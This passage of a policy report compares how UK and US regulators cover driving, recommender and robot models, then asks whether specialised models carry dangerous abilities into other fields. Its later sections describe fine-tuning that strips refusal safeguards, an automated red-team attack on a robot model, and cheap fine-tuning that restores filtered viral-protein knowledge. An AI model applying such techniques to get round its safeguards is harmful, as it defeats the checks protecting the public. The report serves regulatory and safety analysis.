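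## How fully British regulators cover driving, recommender and robot models

British law already includes Smith's idea of judging the company behind a vehicle. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company that wants its cars to drive themselves on Great Britain's roads must be of good repute, financially sound and capable of meeting its obligations. Britain has no frontier AI law, so sector regulation can work only if each kind of specialised model has a regulator with enough power over it.

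### Driving models

The Secretary of State for Transport decides whether to authorise a vehicle as self-driving. The vehicle must have a feature designed to let it travel autonomously, and must be able to do so safely and legally. Travelling autonomously means that equipment controls the vehicle and nobody is watching the road ready to step in. Ministers must publish safety principles intended to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

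An authorisation applies to particular features in particular circumstances. The department could let the carmaker's model drive on motorways in dry weather but not in cities. The authorisation does not depend on how much compute the carmaker used.

The Act then makes an "authorised self-driving entity", probably the carmaker or its software supplier, answerable to the government for how each authorised vehicle drives. Some features will need a person in the car who can take over when asked. That person can't be prosecuted for offences such as speeding while the feature is driving, but must still make sure the car is insured. If the car needs nobody on board to take over, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. British regulators could therefore directly examine remote assistants such as the one whose wrong answer sent a Waymo taxi past a school bus. Under a 2018 law, if a car injures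 someone while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

After launch, the department will also be able to demand data, issue fines, and change, suspend or withdraw an authorisation. If an update made the carmaker's cars edge through red lights, the department could suspend the feature because the cars no longer met the self-driving test. NHTSA, by contrast, would have to build a case that the cars had a defect. The Act also makes it a crime for a company to withhold safety information or give false safety information, with heavier penalties if this leads to death or serious injury. That would cover conduct like Cruise's after its 2023 crash. Separate inspectors will investigate incidents to find out what went wrong, without assigning blame.

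Most of this scheme is not yet in operation. Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but the authorisation system depends on detailed regulations, and the government plans to have it fully running in the second half of 2027. Ministers brought forward the scheme's permits for automated taxi and bus services, aiming to allow small commercial pilots from spring 2026. A permit can last up to five years, and a taxi-like service also needs the consent of the local licensing authority. The carmaker could seek a permit for a small robotaxi service, but it can't yet get its model authorised for private cars.

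Even the full scheme will leave out driver assistance that a human must supervise. A carmaker could put the same model in a car whose owner must watch the road and remains responsible for the driving. Ordinary vehicle approval and recall rules would still apply to the car. The gap is a weakness because people tend to stop paying attention to a system that is nearly always right. The Act partly addresses this by restricting the marketing of such cars as self-driving.

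### Recommenders

The Online Safety Act 2023 covers many recommenders explicitly. When a platform assesses the risk of illegal content, it must consider how easily, quickly and widely its algorithms let that content spread. It must also carry out a further assessment before making a significant change to the service. If the social media company replaced its recommender with the one it trained using 2 × 10^26 FLOP, that would almost certainly be a significant change.

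The company does this assessment itself, and Ofcom doesn't have to approve the result before launch. In February 2026, a member of the Joint Committee on Human Rights suggested to Ofcom, the data regulator and the equality commission that none of them could give or refuse prior approval for a new AI product, and none disagreed.

The rules are more specific for children. Under Ofcom's code of practice, platforms with risky recommenders should keep posts that promote suicide, self-harm or eating disorders out of children's feeds, and make other harmful material, such as violent posts, less prominent. A platform can use different measures if it can show that they meet its duties. Ofcom can demand information about an algorithm and require the company to test or demonstrate it, so it doesn't have to rely on setting up accounts and watching what appears.

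Andrew Breeze of Ofcom told the committee that the regulator applies two tests to decide whether it has jurisdiction. It first asks whether the service is a user-to-user platform, a search service or a provider of pornography. It then asks whether the Act covers the harm. Broadly, the Act covers illegal content and legal content that is harmful to children.

The first question excludes some large recommenders. An online shop or a film streaming service might train a model as big as the social media company's, but its users mostly see products or films that the company has chosen to offer. A shop still has to obey consumer and data protection law, and some streaming services must follow broadcasting rules, but neither would have to assess its recommender under the Online Safety Act as a social network does.

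The gap is larger for the second question. Suppose the social media company's recommender learns that false stories about an election hold adults' attention and starts showing more of them. Ofcom can act if the stories amount to a crime, such as foreign interference, but Breeze said that establishing foreign interference means tracing the stories to a foreign actor, or at least having reasonable grounds to do so. Ofcom has no power over ordinary legal misinformation. Breeze knew of no other British body that regulates it, although some platforms act on it in response to the EU's Digital Services Act. If discriminatory posts are legal, Ofcom can at most require platforms to protect children from certain kinds.

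The Act also deals poorly with compulsive use. A platform has to consider features that affect how long children spend on it, such as autoplay, but only as part of assessing how content might harm them. A feed of harmless football clips that keeps a 13-year-old awake late into the night would be hard to challenge under the Act. When Breeze gave evidence, the government was considering a social media ban for under-16s, which would keep them away from the feed without changing how it works.

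Parliament chose some of these limits. Breeze pointed out that Parliament, when it passed the Act, explicitly decided not to cover legal content that harms only adults. A frontier law would not cover that content either, and giving Ofcom more engineers would not extend its powers.

Other regulators can deal with some of the remaining harms. The Equality and Human Rights Commission can examine the data behind a recommender that discriminates. The data regulator can look at how a platform uses personal data, and it will be able to require technical reports, including from outside experts at the platform's expense.

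Breeze also said that Ofcom has no powers over the "upstream layer", the AI models that other companies build their services on, so it finds working with AISI useful. This limit matters little when a platform trains its own recommender, because Ofcom can question the company about both the model and the service. It would matter more if the platform had adapted a language model from an outside lab.

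### The investigation of Grok on X

Ofcom has tested some of these powers in its investigation of Grok on the social network X. Grok is xAI's chatbot, built on a general-purpose model. It has an account on X, where users could ask it to produce images. At the start of 2026, people reported that users were creating and sharing sexualised images of real people, including children.

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. By 15 January, X had told the regulator that it had taken measures to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people, according to Ofcom (2026). Ofcom welcomed this but kept the investigation open to find out what had gone wrong.

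Because X is a user-to-user service, Ofcom could investigate whether it had properly assessed the risk of illegal images and removed them quickly. Ofcom's *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026), published on 3 February, explained that the Act did not cover a chatbot if people could interact only with the chatbot, it didn't search several websites or databases, and it couldn't generate pornography. Even if the Act covered a chatbot, it didn't necessarily cover everything the chatbot produced. Ofcom therefore could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok app. It was still considering whether xAI had broken the rules on age checks for pornography. The data regulator opened its own investigation into X and xAI, which covered Grok's development as well as its use.

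The same model could therefore produce the same illegal image in two places, and Ofcom could investigate only one of them. This gap concerns chatbots and image generators, which Breeze called "edge cases". A social network's recommender falls clearly within the Act because it ranks posts that users share.

The investigation gives some indication of how quickly Ofcom could deal with a faulty recommender. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), the case was still open on 14 October, nine months after it began. Ofcom had found that accounts that hadn't passed an age check could access some pornography on X in certain circumstances, a problem not directly related to the reports about Grok. X fixed it immediately. Ofcom then set aside the part of the case about children's safety duties, without making any findings, to concentrate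 on illegal content. It planned another update before the end of the year.

Ofcom got two changes from X without issuing a fine, though public anger and investigations in other countries probably contributed to the first change. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

Ofcom has had trouble collecting fines from smaller companies. *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom's head of online safety to a House of Lords committee, reports 31 fines against 11 providers, worth over £7 million in total. Only two providers had paid, and they paid £135,000 between them, less than 2% of the total. Most of the companies Ofcom had pursued were small and based abroad, and some had organised themselves to avoid enforcement. Griffiths thinks large platforms are more likely to pay, because they tend to have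 British assets that courts can seize. A company that can afford to train a recommender with 2 × 10^26 FLOP is likely to have such assets.

A slow response would be a bigger problem. Suppose a new version of the recommender starts sending self-harm videos to thousands of teenagers on a Friday night. Ofcom can ask a court to cut off the platform's advertisers or payment services, or to block access to it, but even an interim order needs about as much evidence as a full one. Griffiths suggested that Parliament consider letting Ofcom order a company to take interim action in urgent cases. Ofcom could then tell the platform to go back to last week's version while it investigated, which would do more to make a large recommender safe than a report on the model's training compute.

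### Robots at work and at home

The robot maker's arm has different regulators depending on who uses it. In a factory, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) enforces workplace safety law, and in many shops, offices and warehouses local councils enforce it. In a home, the Office for Product Safety and Standards leads nationally on consumer products, and councils' trading standards officers do much of the enforcement. If the maker sells the arm to hospitals as a medical device, the medicines regulator is responsible as well.

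Before selling the arm, the maker has to assess its dangers, keep a technical file and declare that the machine meets the safety requirements. For most machinery, no official checks this before the sale. Employers who buy the arm must make sure people can work safely around it. An HSE inspector who thinks the arm could seriously injure someone can order the employer to stop using it immediately.

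Households have no equivalent duty to keep checking a robot they have bought. The maker may sell only safe products and must tell the authorities if it discovers a danger. Regulators can order it to withdraw or recall the product. Internet-connected products must also meet basic security rules. For example, they can't all have the same simple default password, and the maker must state how long it will provide security updates. These security rules make it harder for a stranger to take over the robot, but they don't address what the model might do by itself.

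These laws cover the machine well enough, but Parliament wrote most of them before robots could learn new behaviour from an update. Suppose the robot maker tests and sells an arm that folds towels, then six months later sends out an update to its model that lets it load the dishwasher too, which means handling knives. A factory would have to reassess the risk to its workers, but a family would probably just accept the update. It may also be unclear whether the AI lab that supplied the underlying language model has any duties, because product law mainly concerns physical goods and the companies that make or sell them.

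The Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 lets ministers fix much of this. They can make regulations to reduce risks from products, including from software in a physical product, and put duties on various companies in the supply chain. They could, for instance, require the robot maker to repeat its safety tests before any update that gives the arm a new kind of task. They can also accept products that meet certain EU requirements, which would be useful because the EU's new machinery rules, due to apply from January 2027, specifically cover some safety components that learn.

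But the Act only allows ministers to make such rules, and doesn't itself set a standard for a robot that learns. The robot maker won't know what it must do about updates until ministers write the regulations. The Act also covers physical products, so a model downloaded separately could still fall outside it. Medical devices have their own legislation.

The table summarises the position for all three kinds of specialised model.

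| Model and use | Main regulator | Check before launch | Powers after launch | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving model in a self-driving car | Department for Transport and its agencies | Government authorisation, once the scheme is running | Data demands, fines, suspension | Full scheme not due until the second half of 2027 |
| Driving model that a human supervises | Department for Transport and its agencies | Ordinary vehicle approval | Recall | The driver answers for the model's mistakes |
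| Recommender on a social network | Ofcom | The platform's own risk assessment | Data demands, tests, fines, court orders | Legal content that harms adults, compulsive use, slow emergency action |
| Robot controller at work | HSE or local council | The maker's own declaration | Orders to stop use, prosecution | Few rules about learned behaviour |
| Robot controller at home | Office for Product Safety and Standards, trading standards | The maker's own declaration | Withdrawal, recall | Updates that change what the robot does |

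In Britain, driving, recommender and robot models each have a regulator, so the simplest version of the sector argument holds, but the regulators' powers vary widely. None of them would routinely check whether a model could do something outside its field, and their powers barely cover the theft of a model before anyone puts it in a product.

### The gap in the United States

American regulators have less specific powers over recommenders and robots than British regulators do. To use its general power over unfair practices, the Federal Trade Commission would have to show that a particular feed caused substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that the feed's benefits didn't outweigh. Ofcom, by contrast, can start by asking for the risk assessment that every regulated platform must have. The commission generally can't fine a company for its first unfair practice unless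 the company has broken a specific rule or an earlier order. Federal law also broadly protects platforms from lawsuits over what their users post.

For home robots, the Consumer Product Safety Commission can demand reports of dangerous defects and seek recalls, but it doesn't approve products before sale. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration covers robots at work, mostly under employers' general duty to keep workplaces free of serious hazards. Both countries therefore have a regulator for a robot that crushes someone's hand. They differ much more on the recommender, and a law like SB 53 would do little to reduce that difference.

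### What parliamentary committees have criticised

In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee accused the Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority of waiting to see what AI would do to finance instead of preparing for it. More than three-quarters of British financial firms were already using AI. The committee wanted stress tests based on AI-related shocks and clearer guidance on how consumer protection rules apply to AI. It also criticised the government for not using a power to bring important technology suppliers under financial supervision. The regime for doing so had existed for about a year, but ministers had not designated any companies.

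Part of this criticism concerns specialised models, since banks and insurers use narrow systems to spot fraud or decide who can borrow. The worry about a few important suppliers is more about cloud companies and general-purpose models. The committee's complaint about an unused power also applies quite well to the driving and product safety Acts, which depend on someone putting them into effect, although the committee was not looking at cars, social media feeds or robots.

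In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called the law on AI "patchy and confused" after an inquiry that took more than 70 pieces of written evidence. It found that many regulators deal with some AI harms but no single body co-ordinates them, and that developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. The committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) calls for a dedicated AI bill and one independent regulator that could set codes of practice and punish wrongdoing. The bill would ban some uses of AI, require prior approval for other high-risk uses, and put duties on companies throughout the supply chain.

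Only some of the committee's examples involve chatbots or image generators. Sexualised deepfakes do, but the committee was also concerned about systems that profile prisoners, flag workers for discipline and recognise faces in public. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the equality commission, gave it several examples of narrow systems going wrong:

- The tax authority used AI to look for people who had left the country while claiming child benefit. In 63% of the cases it flagged, they hadn't left permanently.
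- A Home Office study of the facial recognition algorithm used with the police national database found false positive rates of up to 9.9% for Black women.
- An Uber Eats driver couldn't log on to work because facial recognition software failed to recognise him. He could afford to go to court only because the equality commission supported him.

These are good reasons to doubt that sector regulators cover every specialised model. Stephenson described healthcare as well regulated and social security as much less so. But these systems are probably tiny compared with the models that frontier laws cover. A face-matching algorithm needs far less than 10^26 FLOP, so a compute threshold set at that level would miss it. The committee's bill would also be horizontal, but it would classify systems by the risk they pose to people, whatever their size.

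The committee also complained that regulators can't test AI systems before release or block dangerous ones. This is true of chatbots and largely true of recommenders. It will be much less true of self-driving cars once the authorisation scheme starts, because the carmaker will need the government's permission before its model can drive. The complaint about liability is more relevant to the robot maker, which bought its language model from a lab. It may be unable to find out why the robot's arm swung to the left, yet regulators would probably pursue it rather than the lab.

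A single regulator would not necessarily fill the gaps in the table either. It would have no more power than Ofcom over legal misinformation unless Parliament changed which harms the law covers. It would have to take over the transport department's work on self-driving cars or check the same model again. It would be most useful for products that nobody clearly supervises, such as the standalone Grok app, and for people who don't know where to complain.

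The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's list of ten gaps, published in November, is mainly about frontier models.

### The cyber security bill and current policy

Ministers have meanwhile looked for powers over advanced AI in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the rules that protect essential services, such as power and water, from cyberattacks. According to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), organisations covered by the bill would have to report a significant incident within 24 hours and provide a fuller account within 72. Reportable incidents would include some security breaches that hadn't yet disrupted a service.

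In September, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that ministers were also exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security risks. In October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that the government would consider strengthening the bill to deal with AI, including systems that escape human control, and planned to examine how organisations could report near misses.

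The government tabled an AI amendment on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment is meant to help the government understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with further regulations and a consultation to follow. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion piece for UnHerd, Elle Smith (2026) reads it much more broadly. In her account, ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make them run tests themselves and penalise those that refused. If an energy company used an AI model, the model's developer could come within the bill as a critical supplier.

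Elle Smith objects that Parliament had very little time to examine such a wide power. This is a strong objection, because so much would depend on regulations that nobody has yet seen. She also worries about access to foreign models, citing research which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. These figures are less relevant to specialised models, because they describe how companies release models, and a carmaker already expects to need a country's permission before its cars can drive there.

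The clause is aimed mostly at general-purpose models and the agents that developers build from them. It might cover a specialised model that helps run an essential service, for example by balancing an electricity grid. A driving model in private cars or a recommender on a social network would be much harder to describe as a critical supply to such a service.

The bill's data centre rules could affect the carmaker more. As introduced, they covered data centres with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if a company runs one only for its own use. An Nvidia H100 chip draws up to about 700 watts, so the carmaker's 20,000 chips would need about 14 megawatts even before cooling. If the carmaker trained its model in its own British data centre, it would probably have to meet the bill's security and reporting requirements. Depending on the final wording, it might have to report an intruder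 who broke in to copy the model's parameters. This would address some of the risk of theft without requiring anyone to decide whether the model was general or specialised.

The bill is not yet law. The Commons considered the Lords' changes on 24 November, and the Lords are due to consider the Commons' response on 7 December. Responsibility for the bill has also moved. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that Prime Minister Andy Burnham had dissolved the science and technology department, sending AI policy to the Cabinet Office and cyber security to the culture department. James Morris, who heads the cyber security think tank CSBR, feared that this would stall the bill, but it has continued through Parliament. Responsibility for AI is now split at least as widely within government as it is among regulators.

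At the start of December 2026, the government still relies on existing laws and regulators and has not introduced a general AI bill, but it no longer claims that this will always be enough. Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) reports that a spokesperson said in September that "we should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient" and promised that any new measures would target identified risks. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, went a little further in October, saying that the government would legislate "wherever necessary". His examples concerned the most powerful AI systems and autonomous agents.

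Ministers could fill most of the gaps in the rules for driving and robot models without a new AI bill, because Parliament has already given them the power to write the necessary regulations. Covering recommender models fully would require new legislation to give Ofcom an emergency power and extend its duties to legal content that harms adults.

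## Whether specialised models carry capabilities into other fields

Neither NHTSA nor the British transport department would normally check whether the carmaker's driving model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. This leaves a safety gap only if the model can do such things or someone could cheaply train it to. A cross-domain capability is an ability that a model gained in one field and that also works in another, directly or after modest further training. Whether large specialised models have dangerous cross-domain capabilities depends heavily on what the developer started from.

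Whether a specialised model is cheap to retrain for a dangerous use depends on the alternatives. Suppose someone could turn the driving model into a useful assistant for hackers with $50,000 of extra training. If they could download a general language model and get the same result for $500, the driving model would add almost nothing to the risk. They would also need the driving model's parameters, which only the carmaker's engineers or a successful thief would have. A regulator should therefore worry when a specialised model offers an easier route to a dangerous ability than the models anyone can download.

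A carmaker can train a model from scratch on recordings of driving, or fine-tune a language model to drive. It can also take a general model, change it very little, and sell it only for use in cars.

### Models trained from scratch on narrow data

Recommenders are the best-documented models of this kind. *Towards Generalizable and Efficient Large-Scale Generative Recommenders* (2026) describes one that learns to predict the next event in a person's history from the earlier ones. Its developers trained it on trillions of events. Its core has 1 billion parameters, excluding the layers that turn items into numbers and back. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, training the core would take about 6 × 10^21 FLOP per trillion events, so it probably used well under a hundredth of 10^25 FLOP.

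The model's abilities carry over between related jobs. The same core can find candidate titles, supply information to a ranking system and score titles that are new to the catalogue. But these jobs are all part of recommendation, and developers rarely have a reason to measure anything else. *LLaTTE* (2026) covers an advertising recommender trained on 128 H100 chips and 30 billion examples, and evaluates each version by how well it predicts people's responses. Such tests could miss an unexpected ability, although a record of clicks contains very little about code or chemistry for a model to learn.

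The Chinese short-video company Kuaishou trained its OneRec models only on sequences of items, and they became better recommenders as the company made them larger. According to the *OneReason Technical Report* (2026), they could not learn to reason step by step because the sequences show what people chose next but not their reasoning, so Kuaishou had to add text to the training. This is the developers' explanation, not a controlled test, but it suggests that scale alone doesn't turn a recommender into a general model.

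Recommenders can struggle even with neighbouring tasks. Kuaishou tested how well HSTU, the design Zhai and colleagues introduced, could use people's activity across the company's services to predict which advertisements they would respond to. HSTU's 64 suggestions included a correct advertisement in 2.8% of tests, compared with 17.8% for a recommender Kuaishou had built from a language model. About a third of the items in these tests had not appeared in training, and a model that identifies items only by number has little basis for recommending new ones.

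There is less evidence about driving models trained from scratch. *MiMo-Embodied* (2025), a report from the electronics company Xiaomi, describes a single model for driving and robotics, tested on 12 driving benchmarks and 17 robotics benchmarks. Xiaomi found that training in each field improved performance in the other. Xiaomi built the model from one that already handled images and text, so the result may not apply to a model trained only on driving data. Still, driving and robotics both involve judging distances and predicting how things will move. I expect a driving model would give a developer a useful start on a delivery robot or a drone, but hardly any help with chemistry.

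A sector regulator can supervise a model trained from scratch on narrow data, and the generality tests in current laws rightly exclude it. But no other company has tested an earlier version of the model, so nobody upstream will catch the mistake if excluding it is wrong. A registration entry listing the training data would at least let an authority confirm that the model was trained this way.

### Specialised models that start from a language model

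EMMA, a research model from Waymo, is an early example of a driving model built on a general one, Google's Gemini. It takes in camera images and produces all its outputs as text, including the path the car should follow. *EMMA* (2024) reports that one model trained on several driving tasks together matched or beat models trained on each task separately. Waymo wanted to use Gemini's existing knowledge of the world, which raises the question of how much of Gemini's other knowledge remained after the training on driving.

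Fine-tuning can make a model lose abilities that the new training doesn't exercise, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The losses range from almost nothing to almost everything. The table below gives scores on general tests before and after specialised training. The scores come from Kuaishou's report, from *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (Alibaba's Qwen team and Huazhong University of Science and Technology, 2026), and from two studies of robot models, *Actions as Language* (Hancock, Wu and colleagues, 2025) and *Bring Back Language to Actions* (Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues, 2026).

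| Specialised model | Starting model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OneReason, a recommender | Qwen3-8B | MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 72.4 | 72.1 |
| LC-Rec, a recommender | Qwen3-8B | MMLU-Pro | 72.4 | 9.7 |
| Qwen-Drive-1.0, a driving model | Qwen3.5-4B | Average of ten tests with images | 67.4 | 66.4 |
| VLM2VLA, a robot controller | Gemma 3 12B | MMMU (university-level questions with images) | 46.0 | 42.7 |
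| OpenVLA, a robot controller | Prismatic 7B | MMMU | 35.0 | 26.3 |
| π0.5, a robot controller | PaliGemma 3B | VQAv2 (questions about photographs) | 53.8 | 8.2 |

Both recommenders started from the same language model, so the difference between them comes from their training. The LC-Rec version in the table was trained only on recommendation and captioning. OneReason was also trained on general material, and it kept nearly all of the starting model's scientific ability. It scored 54.0 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard questions in physics, chemistry and biology, compared with 56.1 for the starting model. Kuaishou has deployed OneReason to help choose advertisements for local services, so a commercial advertising recommender can answer hard science questions about as well as the general model it was built from.

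The training method, as well as the data, affects how capable a specialised model is in other fields. *ReRec* (2026) compares two ways of turning a language model into a recommendation assistant. Training it to imitate example answers reduced its knowledge score by 80% and its reasoning score by 15.7%. Reinforcement fine-tuning, which rewards the model for good recommendations, preserved its knowledge and raised its reasoning score by 21.6%.

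Qwen-Drive's developers deliberately protected its general abilities. About 31% of the examples in the main fine-tuning stage were unrelated to driving. The developers then froze the language model while they trained a separate planner, with about 1.1 billion parameters, to choose the car's path. They had a commercial reason to preserve these abilities, as carmakers are starting to run the driving system and the dashboard assistant on one computer, and a single model that does both is cheaper than two. Alpamayo-1.5, another driving model built on a general one, averaged only 14.7 on the same ten tests. *AutoMoT* (2026) found that the effect of driving data varied from test to test, and that fine-tuning mainly damaged high-level reasoning.

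Forgetting can also make a car less safe. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Adaptation*, tested driving models on 1,000 images of rare road scenes, with objects such as animals and debris. After fine-tuning, published models retained 30% to 74% of their starting model's ability to notice the important objects, and the model that retained the most had learned from the most varied data. NHTSA would therefore want a driving model to keep its general knowledge, although keeping it makes it harder for a frontier authority to accept the model as specialised.

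Robot controllers show that general knowledge can help a model do its job without being available for anything else. Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, trained π0.5 jointly on web material and recordings of robots. *π0.5* (2025) reports that in one set of trials in mock homes, leaving out the web data made no significant difference to the robot's success. In another, the robot did significantly worse with unfamiliar kinds of object when the web data was left out. *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training* (2026) similarly found that varied images and text, along with data from other robots, helped on new tasks without changing performance on familiar ones. Knowledge from the web therefore does affect the robot's movements, but when Aissi and colleagues asked π0.5 ordinary questions about photographs, it got 8% right.

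Other robot models have lost even more. OpenVLA scored zero on ten of the twelve tests that Hancock and colleagues gave it. In *TwinBrainVLA* (2026), training only on robot data cut a model's score on an object-recognition test from 88.87% to 0.04%, and using general data for half of the training did not prevent the damage.

### Whether the lost abilities are really gone

A model can fail a test because it no longer knows the answer or because it no longer answers in the required form. LC-Rec scored 17% on GPQA-Diamond, where guessing among four options would give 25%, so it probably failed to give valid answers to many questions. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* counts invalid answers as zero and warns that Alpamayo's poor result on one driving test may partly reflect trouble with instructions and input formats. If the knowledge is still there, a little more training might make it usable again, so a low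 score on the finished product is weak evidence that a model is harmless.

Aissi and colleagues found a way to restore π0.5's lost abilities without retraining it. They isolated what the robot training had changed by subtracting the parameters of PaliGemma, the model π0.5 started from. They split this change into many components and learned how much of each to keep. The combined model scored 48.7 on the photograph questions, close to PaliGemma's 53.8, and still completed about 90% of the robot tasks. Averaging PaliGemma with π0-FAST, another robot model built from it, gave a model that failed at the robot tasks.

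The method makes a robot more versatile without creating a new route to a dangerous ability. Recovering dangerous knowledge from the robot this way requires a copy of the original model, and anyone who has one can already ask it the same questions.

Developers can also avoid most of the loss. Hancock and colleagues described a robot's movements in words, such as moving forward by a few centimetres, so that the robot data looked more like what the language model had already learned from. This let them fine-tune the model by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. The fine-tuned model kept over 85% of the starting model's performance on questions about images. It could also follow instructions in Hindi, Mandarin and Spanish, which the robot data did not include.

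As these methods spread, more specialised models will probably keep the abilities they started with, so the results for OpenVLA and π0.5 are a poor guide to what robot makers will sell in 2028.

### Whether duties on the base developer are enough

The developer of the original language model, or base developer, is usually best placed to test it for dangerous knowledge. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes Google's tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, machine-learning research and deception. The model did not reach the level that Google considers critical in any of these areas. It was significantly better than earlier models at helping with cyberattacks, so Google began testing for this ability more often.

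If a carmaker fine-tuned such a model on recordings of roads, the new training would be very unlikely to improve its knowledge of weapons. The base developer's test results would give a rough upper limit on what the driving model could do, so repeating every test would waste money.

Robot developers report quite different tests. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) covers whether a model recognises that someone might get hurt and whether it respects limits such as a maximum load of 10 kg per arm. Google also used an automated attacker, which in one case got a model to point at an object that wasn't there. These results would be useful to a workplace safety inspector, but the tests don't cover cyberattacks. We found no published test of whether a driving model, robot controller or recommender can help with weapons or hacking, although a developer may have run one privately or reported it somewhere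 obscure. Scores on science exams are the closest substitute, but they measure knowledge of subjects such as chemistry, which falls far short of the ability to help with a weapon.

Duties on the base developer could still leave three gaps, one of which concerns refusals. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill et al., 2026) cites several studies showing that fine-tuning can easily undo safeguards added after the main training. A carmaker that fine-tunes a model could weaken its refusals by accident and then let passengers talk to it through the dashboard. Even without any new knowledge, the model might answer questions that the original would have refused. The carmaker should test the refusals again before launch.

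A frontier law may also not cover the starting model. Qwen3.5-4B, with 4 billion parameters, would need more than 400 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP. This gap is less of a concern because small models tend to be less capable and anyone can download this one anyway.

The most serious gap arises when the new training data are hazardous. Suppose the robot maker fine-tunes its controller to work in a chemistry laboratory, using thousands of recorded procedures. The AI lab tested the language model before it learned these procedures. The robot maker uses too little compute to count as a frontier developer, and a workplace inspector would mainly check whether the arm might hit someone or spill acid. Someone should repeat the relevant tests on the finished model, and the robot maker is the only company that can arrange this.

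For an ordinary driving model or recommender, duties on the base model's developer are probably enough if a law covers that developer. The sector regulator should ask the company which base model it started from and obtain the developer's test results for that model. The regulator needs new tests only if the public can ask the finished model free-form questions, or if the fine-tuning data come from a field such as chemistry, biology or computer security.

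### General models sold for one use

Many companies instruct a general model to do one job, such as answering a bank's customers, instead of fine-tuning it. *OffTopicEval* (2025) tested whether models with an assigned purpose refuse requests outside it. All of them were unreliable, though reminding a model of its purpose in the prompt helped substantially. Even a model that refused every such request would keep its other abilities, and someone who obtained its parameters could run it without the instruction.

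Companies will be more tempted to do this as general models get better at specialised work. When the Qwen team tested a range of models on questions about driving, the unmodified Qwen3.5-4B averaged 63.5. Only Qwen-Drive scored higher, at 69.4, and the best rival built for driving or robotics scored 60.3. However, answering questions about driving is much easier than driving.

General models are still poor recommenders. Without training on Kuaishou's data, GPT-5.4 suggested a live stream that the person went on to choose in 7.2% of tests, compared with 21.1% for OneReason. This is partly because GPT-5.4 could only describe a suitable stream in words, and a separate search then had to find the closest match.

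The law should treat a general model as general whatever its developer sells it for. The EU's definition mostly does this, but California's may not. If a carmaker uses a model made by an AI lab, the lab's duties should cover the model's dangerous knowledge, and the sector regulator can check the product. If the carmaker trained the model itself, nobody else will have tested it, so the carmaker should have the same duties as a lab, even if its customers only use the model for driving.

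### Biological models as the hard case

A protein language model learns from the sequences of amino acids that make up proteins, usually by filling in parts that the developer has hidden. Researchers use such models in medicine, but someone might also use them to help design a more dangerous virus. They are narrow and fairly cheap to train, and either trait puts them outside a law aimed at large general-purpose models.

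Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, trained these models at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Each saw about 315 billion tokens, so the largest used roughly 6 × 10^21 FLOP by Epoch AI's rule. That is less than a tenth of the 10^23 threshold that Executive Order 14110 set for biological models, and less than a thousandth of 10^25 FLOP.

This example is difficult for both sides. Supporters of sector regulation have to explain which regulator would supervise a protein model that a university puts online for free, since a medicines regulator examines drugs and the model may never lead to one. Supporters of a frontier law can say that a narrow model may be dangerous, but the danger is in its own field, and their compute thresholds would not cover the model. Like the drug-discovery system that found toxic molecules, the example supports rules written for biology and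 chemistry more than a law on large models in general.

The study's main experiment also provides some of the best evidence on how abilities transfer. The researchers trained some models on all the available proteins and others on data without any from viruses. The filtered models were worse at predicting viral proteins, by a margin that grew with model size, but just as good at predicting the rest. When the researchers removed only some virus families, performance on the others hardly changed. Even within biology, a model mostly needed examples from a particular family to predict its proteins well.

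But fine-tuning on the removed sequences brought the largest model up to the level of an unfiltered one for less than $80 of computing time. This took at most 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP, about 0.4% of the compute used in the original training. The filtered model had already learned a great deal about proteins in general, and that knowledge applies to viral proteins too. A regulator that tested only the model as released would have badly underestimated how little training it needed to match an unfiltered one.

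These tests measured how well the models predict viral proteins, not their ability to cause harm, and nobody yet has a good way to infer the second from the first. The researchers trained each model only once and assumed that an attacker could easily get the right data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) sets out a broader test using Evo 2, a model of genomes whose developers left viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its training data. The test compares the model's performance on three tasks before and after fine-tuning. One of the tasks is predicting how severe a disease a virus causes.

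Because filtering the training data is so easy to reverse, Maiwald and colleagues suggest also controlling access to the models or to the most sensitive data. Either measure would address biological risk directly without affecting models used in cars or social media feeds.

The carmaker's case depends on how far these results extend. Viral proteins are much closer to other proteins than chemistry is to road video, and nobody appears to have measured how much it would take to adapt a model from road video to chemistry.

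### An experiment with a fixed budget

AISI or a university could measure it. The researchers would train three models with the same total compute, say 10^22 FLOP, and add a fourth with no training at all:

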